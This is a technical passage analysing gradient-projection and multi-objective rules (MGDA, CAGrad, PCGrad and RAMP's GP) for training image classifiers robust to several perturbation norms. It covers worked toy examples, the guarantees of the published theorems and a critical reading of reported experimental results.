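Two other rules also look for a step that suits every loss. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012. It considers all weighted averages of the gradients, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and uses the shortest one. For two losses, the weight on A is:

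B·(B − A) / |A − B|², limited to the range from 0 to 1

With A = (3, 1) and B = (−2, 1), this is 10/25 = 0.4. The average is then (0, 1), the same direction that α = 0.6 gave under scalarization. For more losses, *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) finds the weights with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which improves them iteratively, using the two-loss solution in each step.

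*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) equivalently describes MGDA as choosing the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across the losses, with a penalty on the step's length. MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero, because then no small step lowers every loss.

A short gradient can determine MGDA's update by itself. If the two gradients are A = (10, 0) and B = (0.2, 1), their shortest weighted average is B alone. A loss that training has almost minimised has a short gradient, so it can set the update's direction and keep the step small while the other loss is still high.

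Liu and colleagues designed conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) to follow the average loss more closely. It searches a ball around the average gradient for the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across the losses. The radius of the ball is c times the length of the average gradient. With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows, its direction approaches MGDA's.

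The table compares the rules on A = (3, 1) and B = (−2, 1) with a step size of 0.01. For PCGrad, it uses the average of the two projected gradients, as Liu and colleagues do, which is half the sum given earlier.

| Rule | Update | Length | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 0.025 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (0.25, 1.75) | 1.77 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
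| MGDA | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

PCGrad achieves the largest total fall here, but it also takes the longest step.

On the linear example with an l1 radius of 2, an MGDA step of size 1 shrinks a by about 5.5% and b by about 5.0%. This step points in nearly the same direction as PCGrad's and is a quarter as long. CAGrad with c = 0.5 still lowers the l-infinity margin because every step that would raise it lies outside the ball CAGrad searches, but the drop is 0.016, compared with 0.08 for the plain average.

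PCGrad and MGDA need a separate gradient for every loss, and so does CAGrad in its full form. For two certified losses, this should add little computing time to CURE-Joint, which already passes two boxes through the network for each image. The main addition is the memory for a second gradient. Starting from CURE-Random would take less computation, since each half of its batch already gives the gradient for one norm, but the cosine between the two gradients would be noisier.

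Later work also modified PCGrad for physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations using a sum of separate losses for the equation, the boundaries and the interfaces between regions. Menon and colleagues found that PCGrad performed worse in some three-dimensional problems of this kind and proposed a normalized version, Norm-PCGrad.

### GP in RAMP and CURE

The GP rule in RAMP and CURE has a different origin. *RAMP* takes it from *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation* (2023), which presents a method for federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Domain adaptation means fitting a model to one kind of data using another kind to help. RAMP treats perturbed images as the data to fit and unperturbed images as the data that help.

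Each epoch with GP goes as follows:

1. Save the current weights.
2. Train a copy of the network for one epoch on unperturbed images. Subtract the saved weights from the result to get the natural change.
3. Return to the saved weights, train another copy for one epoch on the robust loss, and compute the robust change in the same way.
4. For each layer, compute the cosine between the natural change and the robust change.
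5. If the cosine is positive, multiply the layer's natural change by it. If it is zero or negative, replace the layer's natural change with zero.
6. Add β times the result and 1 − β times the robust change to the saved weights. The next epoch starts from there.

RAMP and CURE both use β = 0.5, so each layer moves by half of the robust change plus half of what GP keeps of the natural change. Suppose that in one layer the robust change is (1, 0) and the natural change is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so GP multiplies the natural change by 0.6 to get (0.36, 0.48), and the layer moves by (0.68, 0.24). If the natural change in another layer is (−0.6, 0.8) and the robust change is again (1, 0), the cosine is −0.6, so GP discards the natural change and the layer moves by (0.5, 0).

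The robust epoch in step 3 can use any robust loss. CURE-Scratch uses the CURE-Max loss plus bound alignment. Any conflict between the l-infinity and l2 losses occurs within that epoch, batch by batch. GP uses only the epoch's net change to the weights and never computes an angle between the gradients for the two norms.

CURE starts using GP only when the radii have reached their final size. Jiang and colleagues first train for one epoch on unperturbed images and then raise the radii gradually from zero, over 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. GP is therefore active for about 100 epochs of the 180-epoch CIFAR-10 runs at the larger radii. One likely benefit of waiting is that it skips the period when natural training would add little, because the robust loss is almost the same as the ordinary loss at very small radii.

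### What GP does when the changes conflict

When gradients conflict, PCGrad edits both so that the combined step no longer harms either loss. GP instead discards the natural change and keeps the robust change in its original direction, including any part that harms accuracy on unperturbed images.

The two-weight example makes the difference concrete. Let (3, 1) be the gradient of a robust loss and (−2, 1) the gradient of the natural loss, and suppose that each epoch consists of a single gradient descent step with a step size of 0.01. The cosine is negative, so GP takes half of the robust step:

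| Rule | Change in robust loss | Change in natural loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust step alone | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| GP, β = 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| PCGrad | −0.05 | −0.025 |

GP reduces the harm to the natural loss only by taking a smaller step. Jiang and colleagues intend GP to extract the useful part of natural training, and think a natural change with a negative cosine doesn't help certified robustness. GP's useful contribution therefore comes from the layers where the two changes agree, where PCGrad would leave the gradients unchanged.

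PCGrad, as Yu and colleagues define it, compares gradients once per batch, across all the weights that the tasks share. GP compares the natural and robust changes once per epoch, separately for each layer, so it can use the natural change in one layer and drop it in another. A cosine computed over an epoch is less noisy than one computed over a batch, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that adding part of the natural change lowers the robust loss.

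GP works on finished weight changes, after Adam has rescaled the gradients, and nothing rescales the result afterwards. It therefore avoids the problem that Adam causes for PCGrad.

### How far GP moves the weights

If the natural and robust changes conflict in every layer and β is 0.5, the new weights are the average of the weights before and after the robust epoch, so the network moves half as far as it would in ordinary robust training. Nearly the same happens if the two changes are unrelated, because the cosines are then close to zero and GP adds almost nothing from natural training.

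When the natural and robust changes are equally long, the combined step is between half and the full length of the robust change. It is 0.53 times as long at a cosine of 0.2, 0.66 times at 0.5 and 0.85 times at 0.8. GP therefore tends to slow training as well as add natural updates. Averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate can improve a network without natural training. To separate the two effects, one could run the same robust training but keep only half of each epoch's change and add no natural update.

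The step can also be longer than the robust change, because the rule in step 5 multiplies the natural change by the cosine. Despite GP's name, this is not an orthogonal projection. Projecting the robust change onto the direction of the natural change would give a vector whose length is the cosine times the length of the robust change, rather than the cosine times the length of the natural change.

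Suppose the natural change has length 3, the robust change has length 1 and the cosine is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). GP keeps a natural part of length 1.5, while orthogonal projection would keep 0.5. With β = 0.5, GP combines a natural part of length 0.75 with a robust part of length 0.5, which gives a step of length 1.09 that points about 37 degrees away from the robust change. With orthogonal projection, the step would have length 0.66 and point about 19 degrees away.

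*RAMP* defines gradient projection (GP) in two ways. The main text multiplies the natural change by the cosine, as CURE does, while the appendix that analyses GP defines it as an orthogonal projection. The two definitions agree only when the natural and robust changes have the same length.

GP's scaling depends on the length of the natural change as well as its direction, while orthogonal projection uses only the direction. Under GP, raising the learning rate of the natural epoch would therefore usually give natural training more influence, so that learning rate effectively becomes another setting to tune.

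GP's scaling could also increase the influence of natural training when two norms conflict strongly, even though GP never measures that conflict. Suppose the l-infinity and l2 losses pull a layer in opposite directions during the robust epoch and nearly cancel, leaving a robust change of length 0.1. If the natural change has length 1 and the cosine between the two changes is 0.3, GP adds a natural part of length 0.15 to a robust part of length 0.05, so natural training mostly determines how that layer moves. With orthogonal projection, the natural part would have length 0.015.

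### What GP costs

GP adds little training time because the extra epoch needs neither attacks nor bounds. In *RAMP*'s timings for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch of natural training takes 6 seconds on an Nvidia A100, compared with 78 seconds for standard adversarial training. Comparing and combining the changes takes 0.04 seconds.

Jiang and colleagues put the extra cost in CURE at about 6% of training time. Their timings on an A40 vary with the data set:

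| Data | Seconds per epoch without GP | With GP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 148 | 154 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 390 | 414 | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 952 | 1,036 | 9% |

These figures apply only to epochs that use GP. In a 180-epoch CIFAR-10 run with about 100 such epochs, the increase in total training time would be closer to 3.4%, if the other epochs take about as long as they would without GP. GP also keeps the saved weights and the natural change in memory while the robust copy trains.

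## What the theory of gradient projection guarantees

Yu and colleagues proved two theorems about PCGrad, both concerning the sum of two training losses. *RAMP* contains a theorem about GP, which CURE also relies on, concerning how close an update comes to an ideal robust gradient. None of the three theorems is about union accuracy.

### PCGrad's convergence theorem

The convergence theorem for PCGrad assumes that both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped. It also assumes that, for some constant L, moving the weights a distance r changes the gradient of the summed loss by at most L × r. If the step size is at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the lowest possible summed loss or to a point where the two gradients have a cosine of −1.

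A short calculation shows why. Let A and B be conflicting gradients with cosine c, and let t be the step size. PCGrad's update has a squared length of (1 − c²)|A − B|², and a small step along it lowers the summed loss by about t(1 − c²)(|A|² + |B|²). Allowing for the most damage that curvature can do when t is at most 1/L gives:

fall in summed loss ≥ ½ × t × (1 − c²) × |A + B|²

Plain gradient descent has the same guarantee without the factor 1 − c². PCGrad's guaranteed decrease in the loss is therefore half as large as gradient descent's when the cosine c is −0.71, and only 2% as large when it is −0.99, although the actual decrease may be larger. The inequality holds without convexity, which is needed only to conclude that a point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

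The exception for a cosine of −1 applies at nearly every best compromise between two convex losses. At such a point no small step lowers both losses, so the gradients, if neither is zero, must point in exactly opposite directions, and PCGrad can stop there. For example, suppose a single weight w has losses (w − 1)² and 3(w + 1)². Their sum has its minimum of 3 at w = −0.5. Starting from w = 2 with very small steps, PCGrad stops just below w = 1, where the gradients begin to oppose each other and the sum is almost 12. Yu and colleagues point out that batch noise would keep the weights moving, but the theorem does not cover noisy gradients.

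If PCGrad reaches the lowest summed loss, it reaches the same target as scalarization with equal weights. For convex losses, PCGrad can at best reach it faster.

### When one PCGrad step beats a plain step

Yu and colleagues don't regard conflict as harmful by itself. They hypothesize that it does damage when it coincides with gradients of very different lengths and with high curvature. Their other theorem drops convexity and compares a single PCGrad step with a single plain step of the same step size. PCGrad ends at an equal or lower summed loss if three conditions hold:

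- The cosine is at most −2|A||B| / (|A|² + |B|²). This requires −1 for gradients of equal length, but only about −0.38 if one is five times as long as the other.
- The curvature along the plain step is at least ℓ, and ℓ is at least ξL. Here ξ is the squared length of PCGrad's update divided by that of the plain sum.
- The step size is at least 2/(ℓ − ξL).

Since ℓ cannot exceed L, the step size must be at least 2/L, which is twice the largest one the convergence theorem allows, so the two theorems never apply to the same step.

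For example, let the gradients be A = (5, 0) and B = (−0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of −0.8. Suppose the summed loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and none along the second. The plain sum of the gradients is (4.2, 0.6), and PCGrad's sum is (1.8, 3.0).

| Step size | Change in summed loss, plain sum | Change in summed loss, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| 2.1 | +1.1 | −12.5 |
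| 6.7 | +275.3 | +10.0 |

At a step size of 2.1, the plain step overshoots across the valley, while PCGrad moves along it and lowers the loss by more than a plain step of any size could. This is the benefit Yu and colleagues intended. But the theorem's conditions hold only at step sizes of about 6.7 or more, where both steps raise the loss and PCGrad raises it less. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an appendix to the PCGrad paper gives conditions that are both.

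Applying this to the l-infinity and l2 losses in CURE would require the lengths of their gradients and the curvature along the step, but Jiang and colleagues report neither.

### Lower losses and union accuracy

A step that lowers both robust losses can still lower union accuracy, because each loss is an average over images, while union accuracy is the fraction of images that are robust in both norms. Suppose a batch has two images from a two-class problem. One has a bound difference of −0.1 in both norms, so it is certified, and the other has a bound difference of 3 in both. A step changes these differences to 0.1 and 2. The average IBP loss falls from 1.85 to 1.44 in each norm, but union certified accuracy falls from 50% to zero.

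Low training losses may not lead to good test results, for two further reasons. CURE computes its losses on small boxes, so a loss can be low even when there is a damaging input elsewhere in the ball. The network may also do worse on new images than on its training images. Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 network for two attacks fitted its training images perfectly but still fell short on the test set.

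### RAMP's error theorem

The theory behind GP addresses the problem of new images more directly. Its target is g, the true robust gradient that an unlimited supply of images would give. The robust gradient computed from the actual training set differs from g by a sampling error that averages to zero. Let V be the average squared length of that error, and let D be the squared distance from g to the part of the natural update that GP keeps.

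GP takes 1 − β times the sampled robust gradient plus β times the kept natural part. Its error is therefore 1 − β times the sampling error, plus β times the difference between the kept part and g. If the sampling error is unrelated to the kept part, the cross term averages to zero, and the average squared error is:

error with GP ≈ (1 − β)² × V + β² × D

Without GP, the error is V. With β = 0.5, GP's error is (V + D)/4, which is lower than V whenever D is below 3V. For example, when V = 1, GP lowers the error to 0.5 if D = 1 but raises it to 1.25 if D = 4.

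Theorem 4.5 in *RAMP* gives the same comparison as a difference. The error falls by about β(2 − β)V − β²D, where D is the squared distance from g to the line along the natural gradient. *RAMP* partly justifies β = 0.5 by noting that β(2 − β) exceeds β² by the most at that value. But the best β is V/(V + D), which equals 0.5 only when V and D are equal. With V = 1 and D = 4, the best β is 0.2, which gives an error of 0.8, compared with 1.25 at β = 0.5.

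### Replacing the natural update with nothing

GP would have an advantage under the theorem even if natural training supplied no useful information. Suppose GP always replaced the natural part with zero, making each update half the robust gradient. D would then be the squared length of g, and the error would still fall whenever |g|² was below 3V. Shrinking a noisy estimate often brings it closer to the true value, whatever is being estimated.

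The natural update contributes the difference between these two errors. This difference equals β² × |g|² × cosine² when the projection is orthogonal and the cosine between g and the natural gradient is positive. Suppose V = 1, |g|² = 1 and the cosine is 0.2. The error is 1 without GP, 0.50 with half the robust gradient alone and 0.49 with GP, so nearly all of the improvement comes from halving the robust gradient. At a cosine of 0.5, GP's error would be about 0.44. The natural update would then contribute more, but still much less than the halving.

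Shrinking an update also has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which the error measure does not account for. *RAMP* links the error to training by guaranteeing that, if the step size μ is small enough, the robust loss falls in one step on average by at least (μ/2) × (|g|² − error). If |g|² = 1 and V = 1, the guaranteed fall is zero when the full robust gradient is used with step size μ/2, but it is μ/4 when half the robust gradient is used with step size μ. Both updates change the weights by the same amount, so a lower error by this measure need not mean a better update.

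*RAMP* also gives a bound for a whole training run, but it depends on a doubtful assumption. Adversarial training creates new perturbed images as the weights change. The proof assumes that, at the current weights, the loss on these new images is no higher than the loss on the images perturbed at the previous step. With a perfect attack, it would be no lower, because the attack would find the images with the highest loss at the current weights. Even if the assumption holds, the bound is only an upper limit on the length of the final gradient, so a smaller bound does not prove faster convergence or a lower loss.

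### What the proof leaves out

The proof uses the orthogonal projection defined in *RAMP*'s appendix (Definition A.3), but RAMP and CURE use a scaling instead. If the natural update is much longer than the robust one, the part the algorithm keeps can be far from g even when the orthogonal projection is close to g.

The proof also assumes that the network has infinitely many weights. An orthogonal projection of the noisy robust gradient retains any sampling error that lies along the natural direction. If the error spreads evenly and independently over m weights, only a share 1/m of V lies along any one direction, and this share approaches zero as m grows. A network with millions of weights is large enough for this share to be negligible, but the assumption of an even spread is a problem. If a share s of V lies along the natural direction, GP with β = 0.5 helps only when D is below 3(1 − s)V.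 This threshold falls to 1.5V when s = 0.5, and GP cannot help when s = 1.

A further simplification in *RAMP*'s theorem is that the natural and robust updates never conflict. The proof comes from *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation*, which first derives an exact error formula with a term, β²|g|², for the cases where GP discards the update because the inner product is not positive. That paper then drops the term because such cases were rare in its experiments, and *RAMP* uses the simplified formula. In layers where the updates do conflict, GP does exactly what the zero replacement does, and the error depends on |g|².

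The cross term may not vanish either. RAMP computes its natural update from unperturbed training images and its robust update from perturbed versions of the same images. If the training set contains unusual cats, both updates may err in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the shared error.

### What the tiny error differences measure

*RAMP* estimates the terms of its theorem during the training of a ResNet-18 and reports error differences between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹². These are squared distances between gradients, not changes in accuracy or loss. Their size depends on the scale of the gradients, so they are informative only relative to V:

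| Epoch | V | Estimated fall in error with GP | Fall as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 55% |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 42% |
| 15 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54% |
| 20 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54% |
| 60 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 49% |

According to the theorem's formula and the estimates, GP removes about half the error. The estimates imply that D is between 0.8 and 1.3 times V, well below the threshold of 3V.

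But these estimates cannot separate the effect of natural training from that of shrinking. If the natural gradient were at a right angle to g, D would equal |g|², and adding nothing would reduce the error by the same amount. Separating the two effects would require the length of g or its angle to the natural gradient, and the published estimates include neither. They include the sine of the angle between the natural gradient and its difference from g, which is only 0.003 to 0.007. The sine would be just as small if the natural gradient were hundreds of times longer than g and pointed in an unrelated direction, so it does not show that the two gradients closely agree.

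The same estimates are much less favourable to the algorithm's own scaling. The squared distance between g and the full natural gradient is about 15,000 times V at epoch 5 and 119,000 times V at epoch 60. With the algorithm's scaling, D grows by roughly the squared cosine times that squared distance. GP would then have a lower error than plain adversarial training only if the cosine were below about 0.012 at epoch 5 and 0.004 at epoch 60, and a higher error at any larger cosine.

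Part of this gap in length may come from how *RAMP* made the estimates. The method it borrows estimates V from single-batch updates but measures the other update over a whole training round. Comparing an epoch of 391 natural steps with one robust step could alone produce a gap this large. If *RAMP* made that comparison, the estimates do not describe the two epoch-long changes that GP combines, so they neither support nor refute the algorithm.

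### Where the argument came from

The argument makes more sense in its original setting. *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation* considers cases such as a small hospital with little data that wants to learn from larger hospitals with different patients. The small hospital's gradient is noisy, so V is large, and another hospital's gradient can help even if it is somewhat biased. The two gradients also come from different data, so it is reasonable to treat their errors as unrelated.

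V is inversely proportional to the number of target examples, but the bias in the other gradient does not depend on that number. Suppose V = 1 and D = 1 when only 5% of the target data is available. GP with β = 0.5 then halves the error. With all the target data, V falls to 0.05, and GP raises the error from 0.05 to about 0.26. Adversarial training resembles the case with all the data, because every training image has both an unperturbed and a perturbed version. Robust training may still need more images than natural training to generalize, but it does not have the shortage of target data that motivated GP.

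In the federated setting, the paper tested the theory on a small network with 81 combinations of source and target data, which differed from each other to varying degrees. The errors computed before training mostly predicted which rule would do best afterward. The paper also estimates the best β from the batch updates, whereas RAMP and CURE use 0.5 throughout.

Its experiments on real images included coloured digits and photographs of wild animals. On the digits, with 0.1% of the target data, the projection rule averaged 82.4% accuracy, against 52.9% for a plain average of the source and target gradients and 82.1% for the target data alone. Projection thus prevented most of the harm from misleading sources but gained almost nothing from them. It helped more on the animal photographs, with 71.2% accuracy against 67.2% for the target data alone.

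### From adversarial to certified losses

CURE's theoretical case for GP is a single paragraph in an appendix. Jiang and colleagues write that the proof stays almost the same when a certified loss replaces the adversarial one, and they refer readers to *RAMP* for the details. The error formula does carry over, because it applies to any noisy gradient and any second update. But its usefulness depends on facts about certified training that the paragraph does not establish.

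One open question is whether D is below 3V for CURE's losses under the scaling that the algorithm applies. *RAMP*'s estimates don't settle this because they come from a different network and an adversarial loss. Another open question is whether GP does better than keeping half the certified update and adding nothing. A full proof would also have to connect the gradient of the small-box loss with robustness over the whole ball.

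The proof that a lower error leads to better convergence assumes that gradients change gradually, and CURE's loss violates this assumption in places. CURE-Max uses the larger of two losses, so an image's gradient jumps when its l2 loss overtakes its l-infinity loss. Bound alignment counts only images certified in one norm, so the loss itself can jump when an image enters or leaves that group. Such jumps are common in deep learning and don't prevent training from working.

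The argument uses a single vector for the robust gradient and does not address two norms, so the formula would be identical for l-infinity training alone. CURE's Theorem 4.2 does concern two norms, but it is about the union error and doesn't involve gradient projection.

Conflict between norms can even make the theorem's result look more favourable. Suppose the true l-infinity gradient is (1, 0) and the true l2 gradient is (−0.9, 0.1). Their sum is (0.1, 0.1), which has a squared length of 0.02. If V is 0.01, halving the update lowers the error, since 0.02 is below 3V. This is an improvement by the theorem's measure, although the two gradients oppose each other as strongly as before.

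### Gradient length and the optimizer

Recent work on physics-informed networks, including the normalized version of PCGrad that Menon and colleagues proposed in 2026, has highlighted two other reasons why a conflict-free gradient may not produce a good step. PCGrad favours some losses over others because their gradients differ in length, and an optimizer such as Adam can turn a conflict-free gradient into a step that is no longer conflict-free.

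When two gradients A and B conflict, a small PCGrad step of size t lowers A's loss by t(1 − c²)|A|² and B's loss by t(1 − c²)|B|², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. If A is ten times as long as B, its loss falls 100 times as much. PCGrad gives the shorter gradient a larger weight, but not enough to make up for the difference in length. Scaling both gradients to the same length before projecting them would reduce that factor from 100 to 10. This scaling could matter as much as the projection itself for CURE's l-infinity and l2 losses, because their boxes differ so much in width.

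GP does not have this particular bias, because it never projects one norm's gradient against another's. Any imbalance between the norms arises earlier, during the robust epoch, and GP does not correct it. Length affects GP differently, since a longer natural change has more influence on the final step.

The optimizer problem is also different in GP. GP combines weight changes after Adam has finished, so Adam cannot undo the combination, but GP measures the cosine between changes that Adam has already altered. This matters more for CURE, which uses Adam, than for RAMP, whose CIFAR-10 runs use stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

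Suppose an epoch is one Adam step, which keeps only the signs of the gradient. Suppose also that the robust gradient is (1, 0.1, 0.1) and the natural gradient is (−1, 1, 1), which conflict because their inner product is −0.8. Per unit of step size, Adam's robust change is (−1, −1, −1) and its natural change is (1, −1, −1). The cosine between these changes is +1/3, so GP keeps a third of the natural change, even though moving in that direction raises the robust loss. With β = 0.5, the combined step lowers the robust loss by about 0.47, compared with 0.60 for half the robust change alone.

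## Whether projection helps in adversarial training and multi-task learning

The theorems about gradient projection do not settle whether it produces better networks, so the case for it depends on experiments. Outside certified training, these experiments come from adversarial training and multi-task learning. The adversarial training studies mostly combine a clean gradient with a robust one, as GP does. The multi-task studies test PCGrad and similar rules on losses for separate tasks.

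### GP with a single norm

The most direct test of GP is in *RAMP* and involves only one norm. Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255, with and without GP. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
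|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial training with GP | 84.5 | 48.3 |
| 40 epochs of natural training, then GP | 84.9 | 48.3 |

GP added 0.9 points of robust accuracy and 0.3 points of clean accuracy. The paper gives one figure per method, without the spread between runs. In its experiments with three norms, the standard deviation of l-infinity accuracy between runs was 0.3 to 0.9 points, depending on the method. If the single-norm runs vary as much, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.3 points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

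Natural training can also help without GP. In another of the paper's experiments, networks trained on unperturbed images for 50 epochs before ordinary adversarial training ended up more accurate than networks that began adversarial training from random weights, both without an attack and under a weaker one (20 steps of PGD). The AutoAttack comparison doesn't include networks pre-trained this way but trained without GP, so it doesn't show what GP adds to a pre-trained network. It also has no run that keeps half of each robust change and adds nothing, which would control for GP's shorter steps.

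### RAMP against other methods for three norms

To train for robustness to several norms, RAMP combines GP with two other components. The first attacks each image in two norms, l-infinity and l1 at the usual radii, and trains on whichever attack gives the higher loss. The second is a logit pairing loss, the counterpart of CURE's bound alignment. For images that the network classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack, this loss uses a KL divergence, weighted by λ, to pull the prediction on the l1 attack towards the prediction on the l-infinity attack.

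*RAMP* compares the full method with five others:

- SAT picks one of the three norms' attacks at random.
- AVG averages the losses on all three attacks.
- MAX trains on the worst of the three attacks.
- MSD builds a single attack and chooses the most damaging norm at each step.
- E-AT picks an l1 or l-infinity attack at random.

The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1.

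| Method | Accuracy on unperturbed images (%) | Union accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 40.4 ± 0.7 |
| AVG | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |
| MAX | 80.4 ± 0.5 | 44.0 ± 0.7 |
| MSD | 81.1 ± 1.1 | 43.9 ± 0.8 |
| E-AT | 82.2 ± 1.8 | 42.4 ± 0.6 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 44.6 ± 0.6 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 44.0 ± 0.2 |

RAMP's best union accuracy is 0.6 points above MAX's, but that is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the two methods may be equally robust. At λ = 2, the default for training from scratch, their union accuracies are equal and RAMP's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher, a difference well outside the variation between runs. RAMP also trains faster than MAX because it attacks in two norms instead of three. An epoch takes 157 seconds for RAMP, 219 for MAX and 78 for E-AT.

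Jiang and Singh took the baseline figures from Croce and Hein's 2022 paper on E-AT, so differences in code may affect the comparison. For example, on a bigger network, WideResNet-28-10, Croce and Hein reported 46.4% union accuracy for one version of E-AT, but Jiang and Singh's own run of it reached 44.0%. RAMP with the same outer loss reached 45.8%, between those two figures.

### How much of RAMP's result comes from GP

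*RAMP* does not compare three-norm results with and without GP, in the main text or the appendices. The closest result is a plot of accuracy against β, the weight on the natural part, with an axis marked from 0.2 to 0.8. Training without GP would correspond to β = 0, which is outside that range.

The fine-tuning experiments start from a network that already resists l-infinity attacks and train it briefly with the logit pairing loss. The published algorithm for fine-tuning has no GP step. The paper's best-known results, union accuracies of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, come from fine-tuning, so they don't show whether GP helps.

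The next table shows RAMP's lead over MAX, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 at three pairs of radii. The l1 radius is always 12.

| l-infinity and l2 radii | From scratch, with GP: union | From scratch, with GP: clean | Fine-tuning, no GP: union | Fine-tuning, no GP: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 0.5 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2/255, 0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 8/255, 1.5 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

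On each measure, the lead is larger with GP at two of the three pairs of radii. This is weak evidence that GP helps, because the two kinds of training also differ in length, starting weights and λ. The starting weights matter a lot at the smaller l-infinity radius, where fine-tuning with MAX reached 60.0% union accuracy and training from scratch with RAMP reached 59.1%.

Later work has built on RAMP without isolating the effect of GP. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) introduced a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. Adding it to RAMP raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at the radii in the table's second row and from 37.1% to 37.5% at those in the third. They don't report how much the results vary between runs, and their RAMP figures match those already published.

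The penalty can also produce gains as large as GP's without addressing conflicting gradients. In ordinary l-infinity training of a ResNet-18, Jin and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.3% with a penalty strength of 0.1. A strength of 0.3, which they used with RAMP, instead lowered it to 46.5%.

### Projecting onto a cone around the clean gradient

Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training (CA-AT), the projection method that Xue and colleagues proposed, gives priority to clean accuracy, whereas GP leaves the robust update intact. For each batch, it computes the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient and the cosine between them, then compares the cosine with a chosen threshold γ, such as 0.8:

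- If the cosine is at most γ, CA-AT adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one for the result to have a cosine of γ with the clean gradient. The result then lies on a cone around the clean gradient.
- If the cosine is above γ, CA-AT uses the clean gradient alone.

Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0), the adversarial gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and γ is 0.8. CA-AT adds 1.67 times the clean gradient to the adversarial gradient, which gives (1.07, 0.8). A small step down this direction lowers the clean loss but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. If the cosine between the two gradients were below −0.6, the step would raise the adversarial loss. In this example, the plain average of the two gradients, (0.2, 0.4), lowers both losses equally, and CA-AT's step is three times as long at the same learning rate.

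CA-AT's reported gains on CIFAR-10 are very large. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 under l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255. The baseline minimises the average of the clean and adversarial losses.

| Attack | CA-AT, γ = 0.8 (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| PGD | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| AutoPGD, which adapts its step size | 63.0 | 40.0 |
| AutoAttack | 35.2 | not reported |

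The AutoAttack figure, from an appendix to the 2024 version, undermines the PGD result. At 35.2%, it is less than half the PGD figure and well below the 47.4% that *RAMP* reports for ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The two papers use different training settings, but a better training method should not score so much lower.

The likely explanation is gradient masking, in which the shape of a network's loss surface makes gradient-based attacks fail even though the network isn't robust. CA-AT's accuracy under PGD falls only from 74.4% to 70.3% when the radius quadruples to 32/255, when it should fall far more. CA-AT also has almost no advantage under targeted l2 attacks, which push an image towards a particular wrong class. Its accuracy is 53.6% versus 53.3% at radius 0.5, and 26.1% versus 27.6% at radius 1.

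Xue and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking by testing with Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients. CA-AT had 73.4% accuracy under this attack and the baseline had 68.1%. But a network with no adversarial training had 70.3%, so the attack was too weak to test for masking.

The baseline's loss weight varies in only some of the comparisons. It is fixed at 0.5 in the table, but the CIFAR-10 trade-off plots include five values from 0 to 1, along with six values of CA-AT's γ. Most of CA-AT's points in these plots have higher clean and adversarial accuracy than the baseline's. The plots are a fairer comparison than the table, but many use attacks that gradient masking can defeat. Both methods also use the same learning rate, which doesn't correct for the difference in their step lengths.

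### Subtracting the clean gradient

GP is based on the assumption that natural training contains something useful for robustness. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting the clean gradient can raise accuracy under attack. Their method mixes the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient, and the gradient from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which is computed on adversarial images after moving the weights slightly in a harmful direction.

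For each batch, ExGrad works as follows:

1. Take a small trial step along each gradient from the same weights. Record how much it changes the margin on each adversarial image (the right class's score minus the highest wrong score), then undo the step.
2. Use these changes to predict the margins for any mixture of the three gradients.
3. Choose the mixture with the best predicted margins, giving most weight to images with small or negative margins. The three coefficients must add up to 1 and can be negative, and their Euclidean length can be at most R.
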